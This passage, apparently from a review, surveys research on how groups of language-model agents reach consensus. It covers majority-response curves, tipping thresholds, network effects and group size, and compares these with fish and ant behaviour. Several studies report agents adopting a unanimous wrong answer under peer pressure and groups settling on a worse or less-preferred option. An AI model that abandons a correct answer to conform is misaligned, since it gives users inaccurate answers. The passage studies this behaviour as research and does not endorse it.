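The k and z experiments show how agents agree but not whether they agree on the better option. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to that question by using 100 pairs of real positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They fitted the responses of nine models with

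P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where h is the model's own preference for the first position.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 agents that started evenly split always moved towards the preferred position. When only 30% of agents started with that position, some groups moved the other way, and at 10% nearly all did. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always ended on renewable energy.

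A majority against the agents' own preference can last if h is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this limit is 0.27. Agents at the limit choose their preferred position 74% of the time when the group is evenly split, but a group that starts on the other side can stay there. More than 60% of the pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers also started groups with 95% of the agents on the position they did not prefer, and the limit correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that returned.

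A preference is not the same as quality, and these agents did not hear votes weighted by quality. The two turn out to have the same mathematical effect, though. If agents apply the tanh curve to the weighted share, the balance points for the weighted lead are those of a group with preference

h = ln(1/Q) / (2β).

The table uses this result, which is a new calculation, for a large, fully connected group at Q = 0.9.

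| Majority force β | Tipping share | Final share on A if A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | none | 80% |
| 1.3 | 0.38 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 99.7% |

As with pooling error, agents that follow the majority less strictly make the group less likely to settle on the worse option. With the tanh curve, however, A wins from every start only if β is below 1.19, and at least 15% of the group then remains on B. The range in which pooling error guarantees full agreement on the better option therefore depends on the assumption that nobody leaves a unanimous group. No language-model experiment has yet tested this calculation with weighted votes.

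Agents follow a unanimous majority much less often when one option is correct and they can judge the options for themselves. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted that answer in 7% of cases, and models with up to 4 billion did so in 28%. As more peers dissented, the small models mostly kept following the wrong answer until its supporters were close to losing their majority. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B followed a unanimous wrong majority on a perceptual question in fewer than 1% of trials. The formula for pooling error predicts a rate of 100% in all these cases.

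On harder questions, communication can still lead groups to agree on a wrong answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares groups with and without messages from peers. Messages raised the share of deepseek-chat groups that agreed on the correct answer from 26% to 54%, and the share that agreed on a wrong one from 5% to 32%. When the same model used its reasoning mode and could exchange messages, 88% of groups agreed on the correct answer and 12% on a wrong one.

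### Agents that hear only their neighbours

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that an agent's number of neighbours affects its decision even when the share of votes is the same, which the formula for pooling error does not account for. They told agents running the small open model mistral:7b how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had.

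Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents with a language model at every node. A mean-field theory that used the measured response for each degree predicted how far the posts spread and how many initial sharers they needed. When they averaged the response over all degrees, the theory underestimated the number of initial sharers needed for three of the four posts. A single α for a whole network could fail in the same way. However, the task differs from a choice between two options because an agent that has shared a post cannot take it back.

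Agents may also give weight to their own previous answer, which P_α ignores. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, reminded agents of that answer and told them what percentage of their ten peers disagreed. They asked yes-or-no questions about green energy, vaccination and responsible AI, none of which came with a correct answer, and repeated each setting 30 times. They compared the results with the majority rule, which has a threshold of 50%. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched half the time only when over 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini did so at 40% to 50%.

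If agents in a fully connected group switched only when at least 70% of the agents they heard disagreed with them, the group would stay divided from any starting split between 30% and 70%, because neither side would hear enough disagreement. With a threshold of 45%, supporters of both options would keep switching near an even split. Benczik and colleagues found both kinds of deadlock in agents that mostly hear allies or mostly hear opponents.

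The thresholds also depended on the direction of the change. One question asked agents whether the financial benefits of green energy made them feel positive about it. Agents that answered "yes" switched half the time at 55% disagreement, while those that answered "no" did so only at 95%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put this question to groups of 100 agents on ten networks, with 20% of the agents in the minority and ten runs per setting. Every group reached consensus in about five sweeps when the minority said "yes", but the fully connected groups never reached it within the 25-sweep limit when the minority said "no".

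Both results on the complete graph follow from the thresholds. Minority agents hear disagreement from about 80% of the others, which is enough to convert "yes" agents but not "no" agents. The thresholds do not explain why groups on a lattice, where agents hear only their neighbors, overcame a "no" minority in every run, in fewer than five sweeps on average.

### Competing incentives

In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. If they succeeded, each earned £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other, which gave agents a reason to hold out. If they failed, nobody earned anything. In most games half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue, so neither colour was better for the group as a whole. All agents updated simultaneously and remembered the last ten rounds.

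Six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large families agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. Human groups in similar experiments had succeeded in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions. The newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 games, or 71.7%. Most agents were more likely to choose a colour if more of their neighbours had it, but the strength of this response varied. ChatGPT 5.6-sol followed its neighbours closely, while Qwen 2.5 32B gave up its preferred colour only when a very large majority opposed it.

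Following the majority did not always produce consensus. On a network of nine tightly linked groups of four, ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents never reached consensus without messages, but did so in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange them. Every agent has most of its neighbours in its own group, so the network can deadlock once each group has settled on a colour, as linked communities do under the exact majority rule. On a network with hubs, agents using the same model reached consensus in 28 of 30 games without messages.

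Well-connected agents had less influence than the results on zealots might suggest, although these agents, unlike zealots, could change their choice. Jones and colleagues gave the five best-connected agents one preferred colour and the other 31 the opposite one. The open models agreed in 26 of 180 such games, always on the colour preferred by the 31.

### Group size and mixed groups

In a naming game, two agents meet at random and each picks a word. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) gave agents two words to choose from, rewarded them for matching, and let them remember recent meetings. They tested QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Neither word was better, but groups often favoured one, sometimes the one that individual agents initially chose less often.

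Larger groups made the outcome more predictable. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents converged on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in 100% at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, the simulations followed the researchers' mean-field equations. Chance also matters less in larger groups under the weighted voter model, but in that model the favoured option is the better one.

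*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed large, medium and small models from seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemma 4. Each model started with its own meaningless label, and the group usually adopted the label of the most capable one. The researchers explain this with a fitted "assertion strength". At zero, an agent repeats each label in proportion to how often it has heard it, much like an agent under the voter model. At higher values, it exaggerates the majority in its memory, as agents with low pooling error do. The strength was 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. In a mixed group, the agents that amplify majorities most may therefore pull the others towards their own starting opinion, whether or not it is the better one.

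Agents' opinions can converge even when the agents don't influence one another. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents, run on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, discuss contested topics, and also ran the same agents alone. Rereading their own earlier replies reduced the isolated agents' variance in opinion by 44% on average. Groups ended with less variance than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. A response curve can therefore overstate social influence unless the experimenter also measures how agents change without peers.

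### Response curves in fish and ants

In *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals*, Ward, Sumpter and colleagues (2008) used replica fish to influence which way sticklebacks swam. A single replica strongly influenced a lone fish. When predation was a risk, groups of four or eight largely ignored one replica, and it took two to influence them. This is a quorum response, in which the probability of following rises steeply once enough others have moved. Like a three-vote majority, it gives a lone dissenter less influence than P_α does.

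For ants, Deneubourg, Aron and colleagues (1990) fitted an explicit curve in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the Argentine ant*. Ants crossed a bridge with two equally long branches and left a scent trail that later ants could follow. If A ants have already taken one branch and B the other, the next ant takes the first branch with a probability of about

(20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²).

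If one branch has had 60% of the crossings, the next ant takes it with a probability of 0.54 after 10 crossings, 0.64 after 100 and 0.69 after 1,000. As numbers grow, the ants thus respond more strongly to a given share, whereas the majority force of most language models in De Marzo and colleagues' tests became weaker. The slope at an even split exceeds 1 only after 40 crossings, so leads before then tend to shrink. With more crossings, the slope approaches 2. If the first 100 ants have all taken the same branch, the next one still has a 2.7% chance of taking the other. At both ends, the ants' curve is closer to tanh than to P_α.

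In *Collective decision making through food recruitment*, Beckers, Deneubourg and colleagues (1990) offered colonies of the black garden ant two sugar sources, one richer than the other. The colonies chose the richer source when both appeared at the same time, but failed to switch to it when the poorer source appeared first and they had already built a trail there.
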